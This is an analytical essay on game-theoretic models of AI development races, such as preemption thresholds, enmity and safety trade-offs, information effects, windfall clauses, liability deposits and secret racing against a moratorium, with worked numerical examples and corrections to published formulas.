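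The printed algebra for two of Tan's propositions appears to be wrong, though his conclusions still hold. Proposition 2 gives the condition for a suicide region to exist as D > ((1 − p)(1 − 2S)V − I)/p. This cannot be right, because V appears in neither threshold. Setting the preemption threshold below the survival threshold gives I(1 − S) < (1 − 2S)(I + pD), which simplifies to D > IS / ((1 − 2S)p) when S is below one half. If the follower gets nothing, any positive cost of catastrophe creates a suicide region. If the follower gets a quarter, with I and p as before, D must be more than 1.

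Proposition 3 gives the region's width the wrong sign. It subtracts the survival threshold from the preemption threshold, which gives 2 − 12 = −10 in the example and falls as D rises. The correct width is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold, or 10 in the example. It grows by p / ((1 − S)(1 − p)) for each extra unit of D, which is 1 in the example.

### What cancels and what does not

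The probability of catastrophe, p, still affects the choice between leading and following, even though the loss from catastrophe cancels out. If the follower gets no share of the AI's value, the preemption threshold is I/(1 − p), which rises from 2 to 10 as p rises from 50% to 90%. At 90%, an AI worth 5 would give the leader a payoff of −9.5 and the follower −9, so both players would prefer to wait.

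This matters for Tan's claim about "warning shots", limited disasters that many people expect to scare developers into cooperating. He predicts that a warning shot alone would change little, because it would raise the players' estimate of D, which cancels out. But an AI that cut off power to hospitals would surely also make people think the next one was more likely to go wrong, which would raise p and could stop the race. The effect is large here only because the investment is a fifth of the prize. As in Grace's game, a much smaller investment would push the threshold for p close to 100%.

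With S set to zero, solving the two thresholds for p instead of V gives the same formulas as in Grace's game, with V as the prize and I as the cost of racing. For an AI worth 5, the prize is half of Grace's 10, so the thresholds are 27% and 80% instead of her 45% and 90%. The suicide region, between 27% and 80%, is a stag hunt. A should deploy first if B is about to deploy, since A would then lose 3.5 rather than 5, but A should wait if B is waiting, since deploying would change A's payoff from 0 to −3.5. Tan's comparison of leading with following shows what a player should do if a rival is going to deploy, but it does not show that the rival will.

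As in Grace's game, a larger D does discourage a player from deploying when its rival is holding back. With the loss from catastrophe at 10, a player who knew the other would wait would not deploy an AI worth 5. If the loss were 1, the survival threshold would be 3, and the player would deploy it.

Tan contrasts AI with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds its fire survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same numbers, a state would launch only if the value of a successful first strike reached 12. But he assumes that the nuclear rival holds its fire while the AI rival deploys, and a state that was sure of being attacked would have much less reason to hold its fire.

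Waiting together is also worth more than the table shows, because safety improves with time. If the players waited until the AI was 90% safe and it was still worth 5, the leader would get 4.5 − 1 − 1 = 2.5. On Tan's learning curve, reaching 90% takes 3.3 times as long as reaching 50%, so players who reached 50% after three years would reach 90% after ten.

On the other hand, the equations understate the harm of losing the race. Tan writes that the loser would forfeit its sovereignty, but when S is zero, a follower whose rival deploys a safe AI gets 0, the same payoff as if nobody had deployed anything. If the follower's payoff were −2 instead, the preemption threshold in the example would fall from 2 to 0, and a player would deploy even a nearly worthless AI to avoid coming second.

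### The saviour premium

So far both players have agreed on p. Tan next considers a player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. For this player, leading has an extra benefit, which he calls the "saviour premium," equal to D times the difference between the two probabilities of catastrophe.

Let I be 1 and D be 10, and suppose A puts the risk at 45% if it deploys and 50% if B does. A's preemption threshold is (1 − 10 × 0.05)/0.55, or about 0.9. If A thought B was equally safe, the threshold would be about 1.8. With the original risks, raising D to 20 lowers the threshold to 0. The more A fears catastrophe, the sooner it deploys, because it thinks B is more likely to cause one. In the condition for racing against a racer, p2 is now smaller than p1, so the right side is negative and racing is rational whatever D is.

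Tan thinks the heads of AI companies reason this way. He names Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have all justified moving fast by saying that otherwise somebody less responsible would get there first. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, even though only one of them can be. The premium then speeds up both, and if safety takes time, the winner will be less safe than it would have been without the race.

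The same arithmetic works in reverse if A thinks it is more dangerous than B. If the difference is five percentage points, A's threshold is 3.3 when D is 10 and 4.4 when D is 20. The harm from catastrophe, D, cancels out only if the two risks are exactly equal, and the larger it is, the smaller the difference in risk that can change A's choice. Suppose D is 1,000 and the AI is worth 5. Leading is worth 1.5 more than following if the risks are equal, so an extra risk of 0.15 percentage points is enough to make following the better choice.

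### How racing adds to the danger

Critics of racing argue that A would add far more danger than that. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racer's premises that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. They argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous.

One danger of racing is war, because a country about to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI would have good reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories first. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to race without running this risk. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and there would be no need to beat them.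 The United States might hide the project, but huge data centres and their power supplies are hard to conceal. Or the adversaries might think they could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Better security does not help much either, because a rival that cannot keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack.

Another danger is loss of control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for any other country to catch up, and such rapid improvement leaves very little time to learn how to control each new system. So p is likely to be high in the worlds where W is largest.

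Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligence powerful enough to defeat other countries would also let the few people in charge of it overpower their own country. A government that races to save democracy could therefore destroy it by winning. That risk lowers W for the citizens, though perhaps not for the people in charge.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how racing undermines safety research. Much of this research tries to find out when an AI has become dangerous, which is of little use if nobody can risk stopping. Racing also gives researchers less time. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety work, before a more capable one replaces it. Solving the technical problem would not be enough either, because war, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines can happen even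 if AIs do what their owners want. Laws and treaties that might prevent these things take time to negotiate.

The racer's best reply is that most of this danger comes from B's race and exists whether or not A joins in. If B is rushing, B's researchers already have too little time. Even the danger of war remains, because by Katzke and Futerman's logic A now has a reason to bomb B's data centres. They also give an example in which building superintelligence is rational. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its AI if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China controls the AI. A state that cares above all about its survival will take the 10% risk. If China were certain to build the AI, the United States would accept almost any risk of losing control of its own.

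Rendall and colleagues have their own doubts about preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and it might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The reply is weaker if B is racing partly because A is close behind. Tan assumes that if A does not deploy, B deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. But B might spend more time on safety once A has dropped out. In the earlier example, where the AI is worth 5, A loses 3.5 by leading at a 50% risk. It would lose less by following if B used the extra time to get the risk below 35%. A would be relying on B to care about safety and to face no third competitor.

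### What the winner wins

The prize may also be smaller than racers believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI at capability level 30, for example, might let its owner dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. The winner would then need a large lead, which is hard to keep. When they wrote in July 2025, experts generally rated AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five would stop the best-resourced state spies from stealing a model. A rival can also train its own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

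In the example where racing raises the risk from 60% to 70%, W and D were both 1, and racing was rational because 0.15 exceeded 0.10. If the winner gets only half as much, the left side drops to 0.075, below 0.10, and A should hold back. D may also rise, because it measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, and defeat is less bad if the loser stays independent.

A racer could answer that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs build better AIs at an accelerating pace, would turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that nobody may be in control of the leading AI by then. That seems right, but some of the critics' other arguments weaken each other. A rival would have little reason to go to war to stop superintelligence unless the prize looked very large, so doubting that superintelligence would bring domination undercuts the warning about war. An argument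 against racing has to work whether or not superintelligence would bring domination, and the danger of losing control does so best.

### Is the rival really certain to race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race against a rival who is certain to race no matter what, and they think no such rival exists. To show how their arguments change the game, they start with a prisoner's dilemma and adjust the payoffs step by step, using the numbers only to rank outcomes.

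| After taking account of | Both restrain | Lone racer | Both race | Lone restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's own view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts about domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, even with the dangers and doubts included, the best response to a rival who races is to race too. In the third row, a player also does no worse by racing if the rival holds back. Only the last row is a stag hunt, and it depends on the claim that countries can gain a lot by working together on safety. Racing might stop being the best response if extinction is much worse than a rival's domination, a possibility that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote and then set aside. D would then be large, so even a small amount of added danger could outweigh the prize.

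The last row also shows that a player may need little trust in the other side to choose restraint. If the other side restrains with probability x, restraint is worth 5x and racing is worth 3x + (1 − x), so restraint is better once x is above one third. Katzke and Futerman use a stag hunt with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for a lone racer, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for a lone restrainer. (Their printed matrix matches these payoffs if the column player's number comes first.) In that game, restraint is better once x is above one ninth. They conclude that a treaty could work even if verification is far from perfect.

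By racing, A may also convince B that holding back is hopeless, even if B had not planned to race. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a true race had started, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving many leading models away. Rendall and colleagues were still doubtful in 2026, noting that Washington had let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China, which would be unusual during an arms race.

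When the risk is high, even a slight chance of influencing B can be enough to make restraint the better choice for A. Take the 60% and 70% example again, with W and D both 1, and suppose that mutual restraint avoids catastrophe and is worth 0.5 to A, halfway between defeat and victory. If A races, B races too, and A expects 0.15 − 0.70 = −0.55. If A restrains and B races anyway, A expects −0.60, which is only slightly worse. A should therefore restrain if there is at least about a 5% chance that B will follow its example. If the risks were 5% and 15% instead, that chance would have to be at least about 59%. A player who thinks catastrophe is likely should therefore race only if it is almost sure that its rival will race regardless, or if it expects its own racing to make the world safer.

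The racer can reply that B has its own reasons to build AI and may not notice or believe that A is holding back. Timing also matters, because a government may have years to influence a rival's programme but perhaps only days once both sides have an AI ready to deploy. Tan distinguishes his model from one by RAND researchers in which players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In Tan's model, the players are already racing, and each takes the other's acceleration for granted.

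However, a restrainer can try to stop B from winning. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could provide more time but are unsure whether it is wise. If data centres became too secure for hackers to damage, the only threat left would be a missile strike. They are more confident about agreements with inspections and penalties, which would make racing less attractive to B.

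### Changing the payoffs

Tan has little faith in voluntary pauses because they don't change the payoffs. This seems too pessimistic about the suicide region, where both players would keep a pause if each trusted the other to do the same. But the players may not trust each other, and above the survival threshold each would break the pause anyway. Tan therefore proposes two ways to change the payoffs.

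He aims to delay deployment until the two players together expect to gain from it. Since both suffer in a catastrophe, V must be at least (I + 2pD)/(1 − p), or 22 in the example. A leader that waited until V reached its own survival threshold of 12 would still deploy too soon.

The first remedy is liability. Before deploying, a developer would have to place a large sum in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, and would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. The follower pays nothing, so this cost does not cancel out. In Tan's equation, a deposit of 10 raises the preemption threshold from 2 to 12, and a deposit of 20, twice the cost of catastrophe to one player, raises it to 22. The leader loses the deposit in the equation only if the AI turns out to be misaligned, but in Tan's text any uncertified deployment forfeits it. If the loss is certain, a deposit of 10 is enough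 to raise the threshold to 22.

Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of a global catastrophe. He thinks the rule would be more practical for disasters that people survive, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and that smaller deposits would still help. He also concedes that a leader might happily give up the money in exchange for dominating the world. A government can demand a deposit from the companies in its territory, but it is much less clear who could demand one from the United States or China.

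Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race by giving the follower part of the winner's gains. A windfall clause, which Tan takes from Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would commit the winner in advance to share what it gains from AI. The share needed to reach the joint threshold is pD/(I + 2pD), which is 5/11, or about 45%, in the example. If the cost of catastrophe is 100 instead of 10, the share is 49.5%. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first, because the follower gets as much as the leader and saves the investment. Tan would combine sharing with verification because he fears that monitoring alone could set off a sprint at the end.

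Enforcement is the difficulty here too, because the winner has to hand over the money after it has won. If AI gives the winner the overwhelming power that Tan assumes, nobody will be able to make it pay, and a rival who foresees this will race as if its share were zero.

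## Leaders and laggards: how the gap between rivals changes the choice

In most of the games so far, the two players are equally good at building AI. Real rivals seldom are, and a developer with a long lead can take precautions that would make a developer with a short lead lose it. Aschenbrenner relied on this when he called for an American lead of two years rather than two months. The side that is behind also has a choice, and what it does can force the leader to act.

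### Racing to the precipice

The standard model of an AI race between unequal teams comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level matters, because its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s.

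A team gets 1 for winning with a safe AI and 0 for a catastrophe. If a rival wins with a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as a catastrophe. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. On this scale, enmity is the same as the first-mover advantage.

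Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ, for a payoff just under s − Δ. Staying behind gives the laggard (1 − e)s, so overtaking is better if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. In equilibrium, the leader therefore chooses safety Δ/e, the highest level at which it still wins, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

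With an enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Gap | Leader's safety | Chance of catastrophe | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.5 |

When the gap is 0.1, the laggard loses anyway, and both teams would be five times better off if both took full precautions. But if they did, the laggard could cut its safety to just under 0.9 and win, for a payoff of nearly 0.9 instead of 0.5. The leader would then cut its own safety to regain the lead, and the two would keep cutting in turn until the leader was at 0.2 and the laggard at 0.1. At that point the laggard has no reason to overtake, because winning with a safety of 0.1 is worth no more to it than losing to a team with a safety of 0.2.

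Close races are dangerous in this model because a small cut in safety can change who wins. The model's percentages are not forecasts, because it makes the very pessimistic assumption that a team taking no precautions is certain to cause a catastrophe, and because nobody knows how to measure a gap of 0.1 between two real companies.

Less enmity, like a wider gap, lets a leader take more precautions. At an enmity of 0.1, a leader with a gap of 0.1 can take full precautions. Bova and colleagues use this to show how a windfall clause, which Tan also recommends, could make a race safer. Suppose the winner must give half its gains to causes whose success each team regards as 20% as bad as a catastrophe. Their formula then reduces an enmity of 0.5 to an effective 0.28, and a leader with a gap of 0.1 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36.

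### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Teams may not know how capable their rivals are, or even how capable they are themselves. Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random from a range between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. They then compare what happens when teams know no capabilities at all, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of catastrophe:

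| | No capabilities known | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. In the top row, which has two teams, a team that knows nothing about either capability has an even chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But half the time it would have won anyway, and it now wins with a more dangerous AI, so it loses half a point as well. The two effects cancel, so the team doesn't cut its safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to this condition, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. The description fits less well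 for companies that compare their models on the same tests every few months.

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team gives up precautions for a better chance of winning, because it wins only when its rival is even weaker and so seldom benefits from its own precautions. A strong team expects to win and wants its victory to be safe. In the top row, a team chooses a safety level of half its capability. The danger therefore comes from races in which both teams are weak.

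When every team's capability is known, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the capabilities in the top row turn out to be 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knew only its own capability, both would be careful, and the winner's safety would be 0.9, leaving a 10% chance of catastrophe. Once they learn that the gap is only 0.1, the winner's safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe rises to 90%. But for two weak teams that are far apart, with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, knowing each other's capability lowers the risk from 55% to 20%, because the laggard can see that it has no hope of winning.

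Which effect is larger depends on the other parameters. Private knowledge is dangerous only when both teams are weak, and that quickly becomes rare as μ grows. Doubling μ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk under private knowledge to a quarter but only roughly halves the risk under public knowledge. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge is safer, as in the row with μ = 1.

### Adding luck

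The team with the highest score always wins in this model, however small its margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) treats research as more of a gamble. It keeps the rest of the model but sometimes lets the state with the lower score win. If the scores are k1 and k2, the first state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m(k1 − k2))), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time when m is 10 and 52% of the time when m is 1. As m becomes very large, luck disappears and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

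Several of the older results still hold. A race is never more dangerous when teams know nobody's capability than when each knows its own, and more enmity never makes a race safer. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because teams won't sacrifice much safety for a lead that may not matter.

Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Under public knowledge, the closest races are the most dangerous, and they are also where a little luck most weakens the temptation to cut corners. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength changes its behaviour much more slowly. Even without luck, the two conditions can differ very little. For the same enmity and μ, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues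 give 49% for both.

The "curse of too much information", as Armstrong and colleagues call it, mainly affects decisive races between bitter rivals. But a race may become more decisive as it nears its end. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what their money would buy, and they spent it in secret. If AI development follows the same path, telling rivals about your progress would be reassuring early on but dangerous later.

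Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's AI cause part of the danger. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them. If the loser accounts for a quarter of overall safety and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know any state's capabilities choose a safety level 22.5% lower, unless they were far enough from the margin to stay fully safe. This worsens the situation that mattered in Papenhausen's model, where a second AI adds its own danger.

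Their historical cases are less convincing than the mathematics. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States hurried to build its own, as the model predicts for a state that thinks it is weak and can't see its rival clearly. But by 1961 it knew it led by 40 intercontinental missiles to 4, and it still went on to have over 1,000 by 1965, so fear of being behind can't fully explain the buildup. The model is also about how carefully a state builds a new weapon, not how many it builds. Sputnik fits somewhat better. The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed how close the race was, and it launched its own satellite four months later.

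### Hiding capability is not hiding a broken promise

These results don't imply that secrecy is good for arms control. The teams in these models have no agreement with each other, each expects its rival to cut corners as far as is advantageous, and they hide only how capable they are. A state that has agreed to stop might instead hide that it hasn't stopped.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past the point where a firm advancing alone would gain no more than it risked. That point might come when another year of advancing would raise a firm's profits by 5% but carry a 5% chance of ruining both firms. A firm can safely stop there because its rival will notice and stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both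 may race until disaster strikes.

An ideal inspector would therefore report whether a lab had stopped, but not how far its AI development had progressed. That may be hard to arrange, since records of a lab's computer use could reveal both.

### Four worlds

States rarely choose an exact level of safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) lets them choose only between racing, with a safety of 0.85, and pausing, with a safety of 1. Racing moves a state 0.15 ahead of where it would otherwise be, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence.

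Four other quantities determine what a state should do. The gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in capability. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W. Every state loses C if a superintelligence is uncontrolled, and C can be any size. Roussel and colleagues call σ technological uncertainty. If both states do the same thing, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

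Most of this is the earlier model in different units. The uncertainty σ is 1/m, the inverse of decisiveness. Roussel and colleagues' payoffs match Armstrong's with an enmity of W/(1 + C), even when C is above 1, which they present as a departure from Armstrong's model. In a winner-takes-all race, for example, a C of 9 is equivalent to an enmity of 0.1. The all-or-nothing choice is new, and it means that a leader under pressure can't respond by reducing its safety slightly.

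Let F be the leader's chance of winning when both states do the same thing, and L the laggard's, so that F + L = 1. Let B be 0.15/σ. The leader should pause if C is at least

- (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1, when the laggard pauses
- (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1, when the laggard races

The laggard's thresholds are the same with F in place of L. In a winner-takes-all race with σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the leader's two thresholds become 5.18L − 1 and 19.73L − 1. The numbers for two different gaps are:

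| Gap | Leader, if the laggard pauses | Leader, if the laggard races | Laggard, if the leader pauses | Laggard, if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

A negative threshold means that the leader should pause even if an uncontrolled superintelligence costs it nothing beyond the lost prize. These thresholds produce four kinds of game, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. Here is one point in each:

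| Gap | C | World | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Preemption | Both race |
| 0 | 5 | Trust | Stag hunt: each copies the other |
| 0.2 | 2 | Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 0.2 | 5 | Safe Harmony | Both pause |

When the two states are level and C is 1, each expects 0.5 if both pause. A state that races alone would win 82% of the time and expect 0.57, so each is tempted to race. If both race, each expects about 0.28, while a state that pauses alone expects 0.06, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If C rises to 5, a state expects only 0.08 from racing alone, −0.33 from a mutual race and −0.43 from pausing alone. Neither state would then start a race, but each would still race if the other did.

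When the gap is 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both states race or both pause. If the leader pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62% of the time. With C at 2, the leader's expected payoff against a racing laggard is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races, so it prefers to pause and risk being overtaken.

The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses. Racing raises that to 38%, but the 15% chance of catastrophe reduces the value of a win from 1 to 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55. Its expected payoff is 0.21 if it races and 0.12 if it pauses, so it races. If C is 5 instead of 2, a win from racing is worth only 0.10, and the laggard does better by pausing. This agreement is stable because the leader also pauses. If the leader raced, the laggard would race too at any C below 16.4.

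### Who is tempted most

A laggard gambles because it would probably lose by playing safe, and in these models its recklessness causes a catastrophe only if it wins. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, report a similar tendency to gamble among people who fell behind in a simple race for money, though only in an exploratory analysis.

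In Roussel's model, however, the laggard races no matter how wide the gap is, unless C is above about 4.2. At a gap of 0.5, for example, its chance of winning is 0.7% if both states pause, and racing raises this to 2.9%, so it still races with C at 2. The laggard keeps racing because extra speed multiplies a tiny chance by up to 4.5 in the model's formula for winning. In Armstrong's model, a laggard can't gain by racing if the gap is larger than the enmity.

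In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard does not deploy a risky technology if it is far behind the leader or only moderately hostile. It cuts corners on safety if it is a bitter rival and fairly close to the leader. In that case, the shared danger falls if the laggard catches up.

That last result seems to contradict the idea that close races are the worst, but both can be true with Roussel's numbers. With C at 2, a laggard that races alone from a gap of 0.2 causes a catastrophe about 6% of the time. If it catches up completely, the two states are in a stag hunt. They might both pause if they trust each other, which removes the danger, or both race if they don't, which raises it to 15%.

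Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to sprint is strongest when the states are level. That is true in the sense that a mutual race can persist at a higher C at parity than at any other gap, up to 8.9. But a race is the only possible outcome over the widest range of C when the laggard is slightly behind, by about 0.13. At that gap, it remains the only possible outcome up to a C of 3.1, compared with 1.6 at parity. A state that is slightly behind gains more by cheating on a mutual pause than an equal does, and the leader is not yet far enough ahead to pause alone. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, also from 2022, suggests a deal to keep such a laggard out of the race, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it.

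A smaller prize also makes pausing easier. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds at parity from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 has an even larger effect on a state facing a racer, lowering its threshold to 2.2. Somebody always wins in Roussel and colleagues' formula, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. They interpret the effect of doubling it as the effect of doubting whether superintelligence is possible, but a chance that nobody can build superintelligence would shrink the benefits and dangers of racing equally and leave the choice unchanged.

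The paper does not estimate C but argues that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters by researchers, a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, and the safety institutes that several governments founded. One poll can't show a trend, and people may be more worried because they think a catastrophe is more likely, not because they think it would be worse. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about the paper by the same authors, published by KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, concedes that the great powers still seem to think racing is worth the risk.

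### What the 15% and the pause leave out

The 15% estimate of the risk from racing has a weak basis. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys like those Grace reported, which were about AI in general rather than a race. In these, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to very bad outcomes. That share is not a probability of catastrophe, and it implies a median answer of around 10% or lower. Roussel and colleagues also cite a figure of 31% from an older survey, but this includes outcomes that are merely bad.

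The number also has two jobs in the model, because it is both the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. The thresholds at parity are very sensitive to this:

| Risk from racing | Speed gained | Threshold if the rival pauses | Threshold if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 5% | 0.15 | 6.8 | 32.1 |

If racing becomes twice as dangerous and twice as fast, a state needs a much higher C before it will stay out of a rival's race. If racing becomes twice as dangerous but no faster, the state will stay out much more readily. The time saved by skipping precautions may therefore matter as much as the danger. Lowering the risk to 5% while keeping the speed gain makes racing attractive at values of C that would otherwise rule it out.

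The model also assumes that pausing carries no risk. If pausing only reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, with the same effect on speed, C would have to reach 6.0 rather than 1.6 at parity before two states could keep a mutual pause. A few years of extra safety research might well leave a 10% risk.

Under the pause, one of the two states still builds superintelligence and takes the prize, which is not what most people mean by a moratorium. A leader with a gap of 0.2 gets 0.88 from a mutual pause because it will probably win anyway. Suppose instead that both states stop under a moratorium, nobody wins, and each values this at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory. A state that cheats then has no competitor and is sure to win. With C at 2, it expects 0.55 from cheating, so the leader would break the moratorium although it would have kept the pause. With C at 3, the laggard would race against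 a leader that merely pauses, but it would accept a moratorium because that removes the leader's advantage.

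## A rival that adopts safety standards in public and races in secret

A state that plans to break a moratorium has good reason to hide it. It can sign the agreement, publish a strict safety standard, and keep developing AI at full speed in secret. Aschenbrenner's main objection to an AI treaty is that a country could secretly race to a decisive lead before anyone responded. A company could do the same to its competitors.

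### A third action

In Grace's matrix, the players choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other. But much real racing is public. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used the announcement to argue against an American moratorium.

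It therefore makes sense to treat open and secret racing as separate actions. A rival that was holding back sees open racing in time to start racing too, but it keeps holding back if the racing is secret. With Grace's payoffs unchanged and p at 30%, a lone racer expects 3, each player in a mutual race expects −4, and a lone restrainer loses 10. Grace does not include secret racing in her matrices, and the thresholds that follow are calculated from her payoffs and are not her own results.

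| p = 30% | B restrains | B races openly | B races secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −4, −4 | −10, 3 |
| A races openly | −4, −4 | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |
| A races secretly | 3, −10 | −4, −4 | −4, −4 |

In this table, restraining means holding back unless the other side is visibly racing. If B restrains and A races openly, B joins in and A gets −4 instead of 0. A pact between two players who could hide nothing would therefore hold at a p of 30%, even though Grace's original game is a prisoner's dilemma at that level. If the players can race in secret, the pact fails. A gets 3 by racing secretly while B restrains, and secret racing is at least as good for A as either alternative whatever B does.

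B's threat to join an open race is credible, because joining gives it −1 − 10p instead of −10, which is better whenever p is below 90%. An open racer therefore has to compare the 0 from mutual restraint with the −1 − 10p from a mutual race, and it always prefers restraint. A secret racer compares 0 with the lone racer's 9 − 20p, so secrecy restores the temptation to race if p is below 45%. A player who believes p is higher has no reason to race secretly unless it suspects its rival of cheating too.

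### How much suspicion restraint can survive

Suppose A would gladly keep the pact but thinks there is a probability s that B is racing in secret. If A keeps the pact, its expected payoff is −10s. If A also races in secret, its expected payoff is (1 − s)(9 − 20p) + s(−1 − 10p). Keeping the pact is better as long as s is less than (20p − 9)/(10p).

The limit is 20% when p is 50%, 50% when p is 60%, and 87.5% when p is 80%. These limits match the confidence a player needed in Grace's two-action game, because a restrainer who cannot see what its rival is doing faces the same choice as a player in that game.

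The formula assumes that A can hide its own racing. If A can't, a sincere B will notice and respond, so A expects −1 − 10p from racing whether B is sincere or not. Restraint is then better as long as s is below p + 0.1:

| p | Tolerable suspicion if A could race secretly | Tolerable suspicion if A could only race openly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 40% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 90% |

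A country that is bad at keeping secrets is therefore a more reliable partner. When p is 50%, it keeps restraining itself until it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be cheating, while a country that could hide its own programme stops once it puts that chance at one in five. The first country's rival knows this too, so it has less reason to fear that country.

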